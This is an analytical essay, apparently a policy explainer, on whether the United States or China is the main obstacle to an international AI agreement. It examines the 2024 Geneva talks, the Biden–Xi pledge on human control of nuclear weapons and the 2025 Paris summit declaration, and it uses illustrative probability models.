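# The argument that Washington, not Beijing, is the main obstacle to international agreement on AI

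## What the claim says and how to test it

Since 2023 governments have tried to agree on how companies and armed forces should build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These efforts, usually called coordination, range from shared statements of principles to limits that inspectors could check. Much of the argument about why they have achieved so little concerns the United States and China. Some who want agreement say that American refusals are now a bigger obstacle than Chinese reluctance. Their opponents answer that China has given up nothing by saying it is open to agreement, and that nobody has seriously tested whether it is.

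Coordination advocates believe the United States and China should reach an agreement because of the dangers of advanced AI. China hawks believe the United States should rely on its lead over China rather than on Chinese promises. These labels are rough, since several writers share views with both camps.

### Why an agreement needs both countries

American and Chinese companies lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Shortly before the two countries' presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* put China eight months behind the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a range of three to nine months in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), a New York Times interview with Ross Douthat, and said the figure depended on the time of year and which model came out last.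 The hardware gap is far wider. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

Either country could defeat an agreement by staying out of it. Chinese laboratories could overtake American ones if only the Americans stopped, and American laboratories would keep advancing the frontier if only China's stopped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the harm from a dangerous model is not confined to the country that built it. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, thinks a real pause would need laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*). Campaigners for a pause mostly agree. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing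 AI*, complains that critics keep accusing them of wanting the United States to stop alone, when almost none of them do. The activist group Pause AI asks for a treaty and says China must sign it.

### The claim and the hawks' reply

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, made the claim bluntly in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025). Since October 2022 the US government has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has tried to stop Chinese firms from getting the same chips through other countries. Triolo argues that these export controls, and the race they serve, have "blocked" progress towards an international safety regime. No rules can win worldwide acceptance without China's government and companies, and American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations even to attend the conferences where rules might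 be worked out. Triolo's remedies include direct talks on advanced AI and looser controls on some hardware. The essay also concedes that the Chinese government's own position "remains unclear", which matters a good deal for the argument.

Chan offers a milder diagnosis. American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Chan thinks Beijing cares more about cheap, widely used applications. Part of the evidence is that Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chip after President Donald Trump allowed its sale to China, even though Chinese AI companies wanted it. A government racing to build AGI would be unlikely to do that. Chan concludes that the American race mentality encourages recklessness at home, but would keep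 the current export controls because Chinese cyberattacks are a more immediate worry.

As evidence that China is willing to reach an agreement, advocates can cite a 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* compiles official speeches, UN briefings, standards documents, signatures to non-binding texts and the views of prominent scientists. It shows a consistent public line since at least 2017, but none of the entries records China accepting an agreed limit on how it develops AI.

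The hawks' argument starts from that gap. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, accepts that both countries want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But he argues that Beijing's first aim is to catch up, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get at American technology. He thinks China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful constraints on closing the gap, that nobody could verify them, and that China would break them if it did sign. The argument draws on nuclear history. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and its military strategists describe arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

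McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows to eighteen or twenty-four months, while talking to Beijing only about safety. If China were that far behind and afraid of American AI, it would have reason to want limits on both countries. The plan leaves open why Washington, with a two-year lead, would accept even modest limits on itself.

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", so American limits would only help others to catch up or race ahead. They think dialogue is wise but consider binding constraints foolish. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, argues that American bad behaviour is not evidence of Chinese good faith. Scientists may be dismayed by the Trump administration's retreat on AI, it says, but "dismay does not make Zhongnanhai's rhetoric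 more sincere", referring to the leadership compound in Beijing.

### Three versions of the claim

"Washington is the main obstacle" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do little for another.

The claim can mean that Washington refuses more visibly than Beijing. This version is about the public record, and many hawks could accept it, since McBride and Thierer recommend refusing binding limits. MIRI's collection supports the Chinese half of the contrast. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) comes closest to this version. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, blames an American urge to build as fast as possible and wants the two countries to make safety a shared priority. Chan goes no further than this either, and is talking more about American risk-taking than about who blocks a treaty.

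Visible refusals have a weakness as evidence of who is blocking agreement, because a government can refuse only what somebody asks of it. American campaigners mostly ask their own government. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published by leading AI researchers and executives in July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what the difficulty with China's leader is supposed to be, and jokingly wonders whether the heads of the AI companies just lack his phone number. But if nobody has asked him, nobody knows whether he would agree. China has also refused in public, for instance when it declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI in 2024.

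A stronger version of the claim is that a change in Washington would do more for agreement than a change in Beijing. Triolo's argument requires this version, because it treats US policy as the thing to change first. Brundage and Werner (2025) reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *America First Meets Safety First*. They argue that how the United States pursues its lead affects how Beijing reacts. Reassurance that America does not mean to undermine Communist Party rule could give Chinese leaders room to take precautions, while an apparent threat to that rule could push them to cut corners on safety. McGuire holds the opposite view, that Chinese unwillingness most needs to change.

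Few serious advocates hold the most extreme version of the claim, that Washington is the only obstacle. The closest example is *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. It quotes Chinese experts who see containment of China behind both sides of the American debate. This account assigns Beijing no responsibility. It also dismisses the slowdown that American advocates want, so it is poor evidence that China is willing to reach an agreement.

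Several people who favour a deal reject this version. Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), says China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to keep the threat of trade restrictions in reserve. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees policy contradictions "on both sides". In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders broke with the bipartisan language of an AI race with China (Axios, *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026), but he did not excuse Beijing. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked both Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

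### The binding constraint in numbers

The version of the claim worth testing is that a change by Washington would matter more for agreement than a change by Beijing. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the obstacle whose removal would most change the outcome, so Beijing could be a real obstacle even if Washington is the binding one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that Washington is willing to make a given agreement is 0.1 and the chance that Beijing is willing is 0.5. Willing here means ready to accept terms that the other side could also accept, since the leading country would always be eager to sign a deal that kept the other in second place. If the two chances are independent, the chance of agreement is their product, 0.05. Washington is the main obstacle in this example, because adding 0.4 to its figure raises the chance of agreement to 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), while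 adding 0.4 to Beijing's raises it only to 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9).

The result depends on the figure for Beijing. In the table Washington always starts at 0.1.

| Beijing's starting chance | Chance of agreement | After adding 0.4 to Washington | After adding 0.4 to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No room to rise |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.042 |

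The top row shows the case where Washington is the only obstacle. If Beijing's figure is 0.1, the asymmetry vanishes, and if it is 0.02, roughly McGuire's view, the asymmetry reverses. If *w* is Washington's chance and *b* is Beijing's, adding an amount *d* to Washington's figure raises the chance of agreement by *d* × *b*, and adding it to Beijing's raises the chance by *d* × *w*. Washington is therefore the binding constraint only when *w* is smaller than *b*. Evidence about American refusals can't settle whether it is, however much there is, because the claim also rests on an estimate of Beijing's chance.

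An American advocate may still have good reason to lobby Washington first, because it is the government that American voters and companies can influence. That reason would hold even if Beijing were the larger obstacle.

### When each government watches the other

Each side's willingness to accept restraint depends on what it believes the other is doing, so the two cannot be treated as independent. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, starts from the premise that restraint makes sense for either side only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that without some view of what the other side is doing, leaders in both countries will assume that it is sacrificing safety to win. Thorbecke adds that Beijing fears safety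 talks could become another tool for holding China back.

If each government's willingness depends on what it expects of the other, the calculation should use the chance that Beijing would agree if Washington were willing. The earlier example gave Washington a 0.1 chance of being willing and Beijing a 0.5 chance overall. If American willingness reassures Beijing, Beijing's chance might rise to 0.8 when Washington is willing. Raising Washington's chance to 0.5 would then raise the chance of agreement from 0.08 to 0.40. But if Beijing talks of agreement largely because it expects Washington to refuse, its chance might fall to 0.2 once the offer is real. The same change in Washington would then raise the chance of agreement only from 0.02 to 0.10.

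An observer could hardly tell these worlds apart while Washington kept refusing. For Beijing's overall figure to stay at 0.5, its apparent willingness while Washington refuses would be about 0.47 in the reassuring world and 0.53 in the other. China's statements while the United States declines to negotiate are therefore very weak evidence of what it would do if the United States accepted.

Brundage, Werner and McGuire all think that American conduct can change China's willingness to reach an agreement. Brundage and Werner disagree with McGuire about whether reassurance or pressure would increase it.

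The main obstacle may be a lack of means to verify and carry out an agreement, rather than either government's unwillingness to make one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, put verification (ways for each side to check that the other is complying) near the centre of their plan because the parties do not trust each other. If nobody can build adequate checks, two willing governments may still fail to agree. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to another possible obstacle, the lack of agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through on what leaders have endorsed. Distrust is still the deeper problem, but the lack of such agencies would explain why a summit can produce little more than a telephone line.

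### Four levels of agreement

A government's willingness to agree depends on what it would have to give up, so the main obstacle can differ from one kind of agreement to another. Most proposals fall into four levels.

A declaration is a joint statement with no means of enforcement, such as the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed at a British summit in November 2023. A communication channel lets officials meet regularly or warn each other of an incident. Shared safety practice means testing models and guarding against misuse in similar ways, and sharing some of what each side learns. Verified limits on development restrict what laboratories may build and let each side check that the other is complying.

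Proposals for talks often differ in how ambitious an agreement they seek. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange technical practice and avoid anything resembling an arms-control deal. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Sharing practice and verifying limits can overlap. According to the article *MAD problem*, a formal agreement to develop common safety tests and share the results would probably need intrusive checks, perhaps inspections or reports on data-centre activity to an international umpire.

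The claim about Washington is stronger at some levels of agreement than at others. American refusals stand out most on declarations, especially at Paris in February 2025. On channels, neither government was refusing by September 2026, when the two agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a line for AI incidents (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). On limits, both dismissed calls for a slowdown that month, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), though publicly dismissing a slowdown is weaker evidence than rejecting a written offer. If other cases follow this pattern, the claim will be most accurate for agreements that require the least of governments and achieve the least.

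### Cheap signals and costly tests

A government's behaviour reveals more about its willingness to restrain itself when it has more to lose. Signing a vague text reveals little, because a government would do that whether or not it meant to restrain itself. A better test is a request that only a government willing to restrain itself would be likely to accept. The proposal to slow frontier development, which the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to explore in September, comes much closer to such a test than another declaration would.

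A government's response to a costly request is better evidence of its willingness to restrain itself than its signature on a vague declaration. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a government is willing. If a willing government would sign a vague declaration 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one 90 percent of the time, a signature raises that chance to about 51 percent. If a willing government would accept a costly request 80 percent of the time and an unwilling one 10 percent of the time, acceptance raises the chance from 50 to about 89 percent, and refusal lowers it to about 18 percent.

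A government reveals more by refusing an easy signal than by giving one. With the same invented figures, the chance that a government would accept restraint falls from 50 percent to about 33 if it declines the vague declaration. An American refusal can therefore be evidence against Washington even where a Chinese signature on the same text is almost no evidence about Beijing. The inference is weaker if the refusing government objected to a particular clause rather than to restraint itself.

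Statements in favor of cooperation deserve equal skepticism whether they come from Washington or Beijing. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected such statements from both countries and found American officials and legislators interested in international cooperation on safety standards. Within a year, the new administration had put American leadership in AI ahead of new rules. A forecast of US policy based on the 2024 statements would have been wrong, and a forecast of Chinese policy based on Chinese statements runs a similar risk.

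For each case, we need to know who offered what, who declined, and what they would have given up by accepting. Formal contact on AI between the two governments began in November 2023, when they recognised the need for talks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The table lists the cases that followed and the export controls that preceded them.

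| Date | Case | Level at stake |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | Chip export controls as the price of a deal | Shared practice, verified limits |
| May and November 2024 | Geneva talks and the pledge on nuclear weapons | Channel, declaration |
| From September 2024 | Declarations on military AI | Declaration |
| From January 2025 | US policy of AI dominance | All four |
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | Declaration |
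| From July 2025 | UN bodies and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China promotes | Declaration, shared practice |
| From November 2025 | Proposals for a binding halt | Verified limits |
| May and September 2026 | Trump–Xi talks | Channel |

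## The Geneva talks and the nuclear pledge of 2024

The best early test of Beijing's willingness to agree comes from the last year or so of Joe Biden's presidency, when Washington was asking for talks on AI. If American refusals were the only obstacle to agreement, China should have cooperated readily then. It took part, but slowly, and the only concrete result was a sentence about nuclear weapons.

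### Bletchley and the two UN resolutions

The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They agreed that the most advanced systems carry particular dangers from misuse and loss of control, and that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin). They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. The declaration did not require any laboratory to change its practices. Sandia National Laboratories quotes analysts who saw the major powers' views on safety converging. The signatures are reasonable evidence of that, but it is easy for a government to agree that a risk exists.

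The United States and China also supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations in 2024. In March the United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. That summer China proposed a resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries in the use of AI, and the United States co-sponsored it. China's ambassador thanked the Americans for their "positive role". The resolutions were not binding, but each government helped the other achieve a small diplomatic success.

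American officials later said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) that their discussions of AI risk with China had "paved the way" for the co-sponsorships. But China backed the American text two months before the two governments held their first formal meeting on AI. The officials may have meant the preparations for that meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January and said afterwards that a dialogue could start within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

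### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Six months later, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* said beforehand to expect no "deliverables", and Washington described the purpose as an exchange of views.

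Each government published its own account. The table draws on the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
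| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| What it emphasised | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and global consensus on it | "People-centred" AI, and global rules with the United Nations in the lead |
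| Its complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| What it wanted next | Open lines of communication on AI risk | Follow-through on what the two presidents had agreed |

Many American accounts blame a mismatch between the delegations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account. But four of the six Chinese bodies on the official lists were domestic economic and technology agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates generative AI. The lists name institutions and hardly any individuals, so those agencies may have sent people who handle foreign relations and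 know little about models. The two leaders of the American delegation were also national security officials.

The Chinese side was led by a diplomat whose job was managing relations with the United States. Geopolitechs concluded at the time that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of that relationship, much like talks on climate change, and that AI safety was secondary.

The most damaging evidence against Beijing comes from four people who attended the talks and spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. These are anonymous recollections two years after the event, and the only participant the newspaper names is an American. They fit the complaint in China's own account, but fit less well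 with what American officials said in 2024, when they called the AI conversations "difficult but productive". Sullivan (2026), defending a policy he had run, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Geneva produced no significant results, but adds that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

American officials disagree about why the Chinese delegation was so dismissive. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that human-level AI was close, and so found talk of losing control of it rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its dangers, as it claimed. The reason matters for any later offer, because better evidence of danger could change sincere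 indifference. Singer thinks this has begun to happen. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. If the indifference was instead a bargaining position, China probably wanted access to chips in return for its interest, and Washington refused to trade chips for safety commitments.

### Why no second round followed

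For three months after the Geneva talks, both governments said they wanted to continue them. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said on 6 June that Washington was interested in continuing, according to China-US Focus. The two governments could, for instance, exchange information on how they were aligning advanced systems with human values.

Talks on nuclear weapons were going badly. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported in June that China had given no "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing strategic risk. China had also declined to schedule a follow-up to a November 2023 arms control meeting. On 17 July its Foreign Ministry announced that it was suspending consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, cited American arms sales to Taiwan and said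 the United States was entirely responsible.

Taiwan may explain the formal break, but China had already been avoiding a second arms control meeting for months. Suspending talks in protest was also an old habit for China. The former American diplomat Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, had warned soon after the Geneva talks that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the US-China relationship.

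In this case, though, Beijing kept the two subjects apart. Sullivan met Wang in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, six weeks after the suspension. According to China's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange another round of the AI dialogue. Sullivan was slightly more cautious, telling reporters that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024)). No further round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

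American and Chinese officials kept meeting in the months around the American election, which weakens the election as an explanation for the lack of a second AI meeting. It is also the most convenient explanation, since it makes nobody responsible. Sullivan did say in Beijing that Chinese officials recognised elections and transitions as sensitive periods. But the August meeting also produced a promise of a call between regional military commanders, and by November White House officials were listing contact at that level among the year's achievements. A working group on crisis communications met in late October and a maritime safety group in early November. The election may have been harder on the AI dialogue, which had met only once, than on these military channels, which had established formats.

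Neither government has said publicly that the other turned down a date, so the record does not support blaming either for the missing round of talks in the autumn of 2024. Chinese indifference probably played some part. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted a channel but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours".

Responsibility is easier to assign from January 2025. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Sullivan is a Democrat describing a Republican administration, but in April 2025 Sandia National Laboratories also noted that the new administration had yet to say whether it would continue the talks. The two governments returned to the idea only in 2026.

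### What Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. China's official summary contained a similar statement about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported, but the leaders signed no joint document.

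The pledge took six months if counted from the Geneva talks, but longer if counted from earlier American efforts. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, in a paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sullivan publicly proposed extending it to other nuclear powers in June 2023, seventeen months before Lima. An American official urged China and Russia to adopt it less than two weeks before Geneva, and Washington hoped for agreement as an early result of that meeting. Sullivan says the negotiation took more than a year.

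The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a system that interprets radar data, ranks targets or recommends a launch would be allowed as long as a person makes the final choice. The 2023 proposal was wider. According to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan wanted a human in the loop for "command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons. Some later descriptions blur the difference, including the Los Angeles Times's statement that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sullivan's summary in a PBS interview, that the decision "would never be handed over to an AI", is closer to the text but firmer, because the text affirms a need for human control and doesn't promise never to give it up.

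Neither side can check whether the other is complying. The two governments did not agree to inspections or data exchange, and they did not define human control. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret systems either country owns, and engineers could change the software after the visit. Even complete access might not be enough to judge compliance. An officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control, but the pledge gives no standard for deciding whether that is sufficient. Sullivan argues more broadly that AI algorithms, unlike missiles and warheads, have no signatures that another country can detect.

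The two governments have made vague promises to each other before. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither state would support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping its companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The nuclear pledge at least commits both governments to something their militaries probably want anyway.

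The pledge required little of either government. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that the negotiators were really deciding when and where to announce that restraint.

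Agreeing to the pledge had some diplomatic drawbacks for Beijing. Sullivan says Chinese officials are suspicious of any American proposal to reduce risk, that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, and that a bilateral agreement would expose a gap between Beijing and Moscow. China had also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI in Seoul two months earlier. Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, and he referred them to Beijing.

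The pledge is slightly better evidence that Beijing was ready for serious restraint than a signature on a vague text would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese government ready for such restraint would have agreed to the pledge 90 percent of the time, and one that was not ready 60 percent of the time. Someone who started at even odds should then raise their estimate that Beijing was ready from 50 to 60 percent.

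### How hawks and advocates read the same year

Hawks can argue that the talks advocates keep asking for were tried in 2024. Washington offered talks, and China put a diplomat in charge of its delegation, complained about chips and withheld for months a pledge that should have been easy to make. Kimmel sets out the reasoning behind this view, though he does not share its conclusion. China has an incentive to concede little in direct talks, and long negotiations suit a government that wants things to stay as they are. Talks also let it look responsible while it avoids binding commitments.

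Those facts are accurate. The Foreign Ministry's own account includes the complaint about chips, and the delay did occur, on one of the easier topics available. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China to rate twelve possible subjects for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress, and nuclear risk was one of them. Seven people from one diplomat's contacts are a small sample, but if they are right, progress on nuclear risk is weak evidence that harder subjects will progress too.

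Advocates answer that a first meeting between governments that distrust each other rarely produces anything, but that this one led to a presidential statement within six months. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal". Beijing also agreed to a second AI meeting while it was refusing to discuss nuclear arms control, which suggests it wanted some contact on AI. Chinese state media went further and put all the blame on the United States. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* said Washington's "obsession" with competition hindered cooperation. The record of 2024 does not support so one-sided an account, since it was the Americans who kept pressing for more talks about risk.

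The hawks have the stronger argument on shared safety practice. American officials came to Geneva wanting to compare notes on extreme risks and their Chinese counterparts mostly did not, so a change in Beijing would probably have achieved more that year than a change in Washington. However, Washington had ruled out concessions on the subject China most wanted to discuss. The advocates have a better case on a regular channel for talks, because Beijing kept agreeing to one, though without much enthusiasm, until a new American administration stopped asking for it.

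The events of 2024 provide little evidence about which country is the main obstacle to limits on AI development. American officials went to Geneva to exchange views, and there is no sign in either government's account that they proposed restrictions on what Chinese or American laboratories could build.

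## The Paris summit declaration of February 2025

Advocates who blame Washington cite the Paris summit more than any other event. On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, China and about sixty other governments and regional bodies signed a declaration on AI there. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. But signing committed a government to almost nothing, so China's signature is limited evidence of Beijing's intentions.

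### What the signatories agreed to

The Paris meeting was the third in a series that began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul in May 2024. Britain had limited attendance at Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries and the discussion to the dangers of the most advanced systems. France, which chaired the Paris meeting with India, named it the AI Action Summit and brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

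The declaration, whose full title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", lists six priorities, though the actions behind them were modest. The priorities are wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and more international cooperation on governance.

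| Subject | What the signatories did | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Announced that founding members had launched a platform and incubator | Any duty on signatories outside that group |
| Energy | Welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency | Targets for energy use or emissions |
| Jobs | Recognised a need for shared knowledge, through a network of observatories | Rules for employers |
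| Governance | Reaffirmed an earlier UN commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | Powers for either body |
| Safety | Praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information | Tests, risk thresholds or limits on models |

The European Commission told EU governments that the declaration would be a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The version that circulated in Brussels three days before the summit, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also has a footnote restricting it to civil uses of AI.

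CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. That list is probably earlier, since the French presidency said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit. Many of America's closest allies signed alongside China, including Japan, Germany, Canada, Australia and South Korea.

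### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States shortly before news of the refusal came out. He did not mention the declaration, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that AI should make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Most of his specific complaints were about European rules on online content and privacy.

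On safety, Vance argued that restricting AI development now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a very promising technology. He said that large companies often ask for safety rules, and that governments should consider whether those rules help the public or the companies. He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. But he called for international regulation that fosters AI rather than strangling it, and added near the end that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". Vance therefore left room for some international rules, though he described none that would restrain a developer.

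He also warned other governments about China without naming it. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and that the United States would block such efforts. He reminded the audience of the cheap, subsidised technology such regimes export, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", and said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner.

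In this passage, Vance was talking about buying Chinese technology and letting it into national infrastructure. He did not discuss safety agreements with Beijing, though advocates sometimes treat the passage as a rejection of cooperation with China on AI safety. A government could share his view of Chinese 5G equipment and still negotiate with China over dangerous models, much as Washington negotiated with Moscow over missiles. But Vance gave no sign that the administration wanted such talks.

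Zhang's public remarks were friendlier. According to PYMNTS, he said China wanted to work with other countries on AI security and to promote a "community with a shared future for mankind", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Vance may not have heard Zhang speak at Macron's dinner the night before. Worldcrunch reported that Vance left just before Zhang began, while The Times, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reported that he walked out in protest at comments by China.

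### Washington's unstated reasons

The US government did not say exactly why it refused to sign, according to the Euronews report *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025). The reasons now given come from leaks by people in other governments or from interpretations of Vance's speech.

The leaks mostly concern wording. The Times reported that the Trump administration had objected to the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and pushed to remove it. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a similar account from Politico. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times, for *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, that references to multilateralism had put the Americans off. These accounts are compatible and fit the administration's views on other subjects, but the Financial Times's source was unnamed and represented a country that disagreed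 with the US about the declaration.

Other writers inferred Washington's reasons for refusing to sign from Vance's speech. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, attributes the refusal to Vance's objections to regulation and ideological bias. Three Oxford ethicists, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also draw on the speech in *Expert Comment*. Regulation is the weaker explanation, because the declaration contained no rules for companies. Its references to "international frameworks" might have bothered an administration that was fighting European law, but they did not require any country to adopt that law.

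It is disputed whether Washington was responsible for the declaration's omission of existential risk. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a Times report that the United States had insisted on no reference to existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. But a draft dated 30 January, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer published in *Leaked*, is almost identical to the final text. It already omitted existential risk, and it included the passages on the environment and the UN that survived.

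If the Americans made all three demands, the French hosts kept the language on two of the subjects and may not have had to change anything on the third, catastrophic risks. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction". American pressure in the administration's first ten days could have shaped the January draft, but the French organisers had their own reasons to leave them out.

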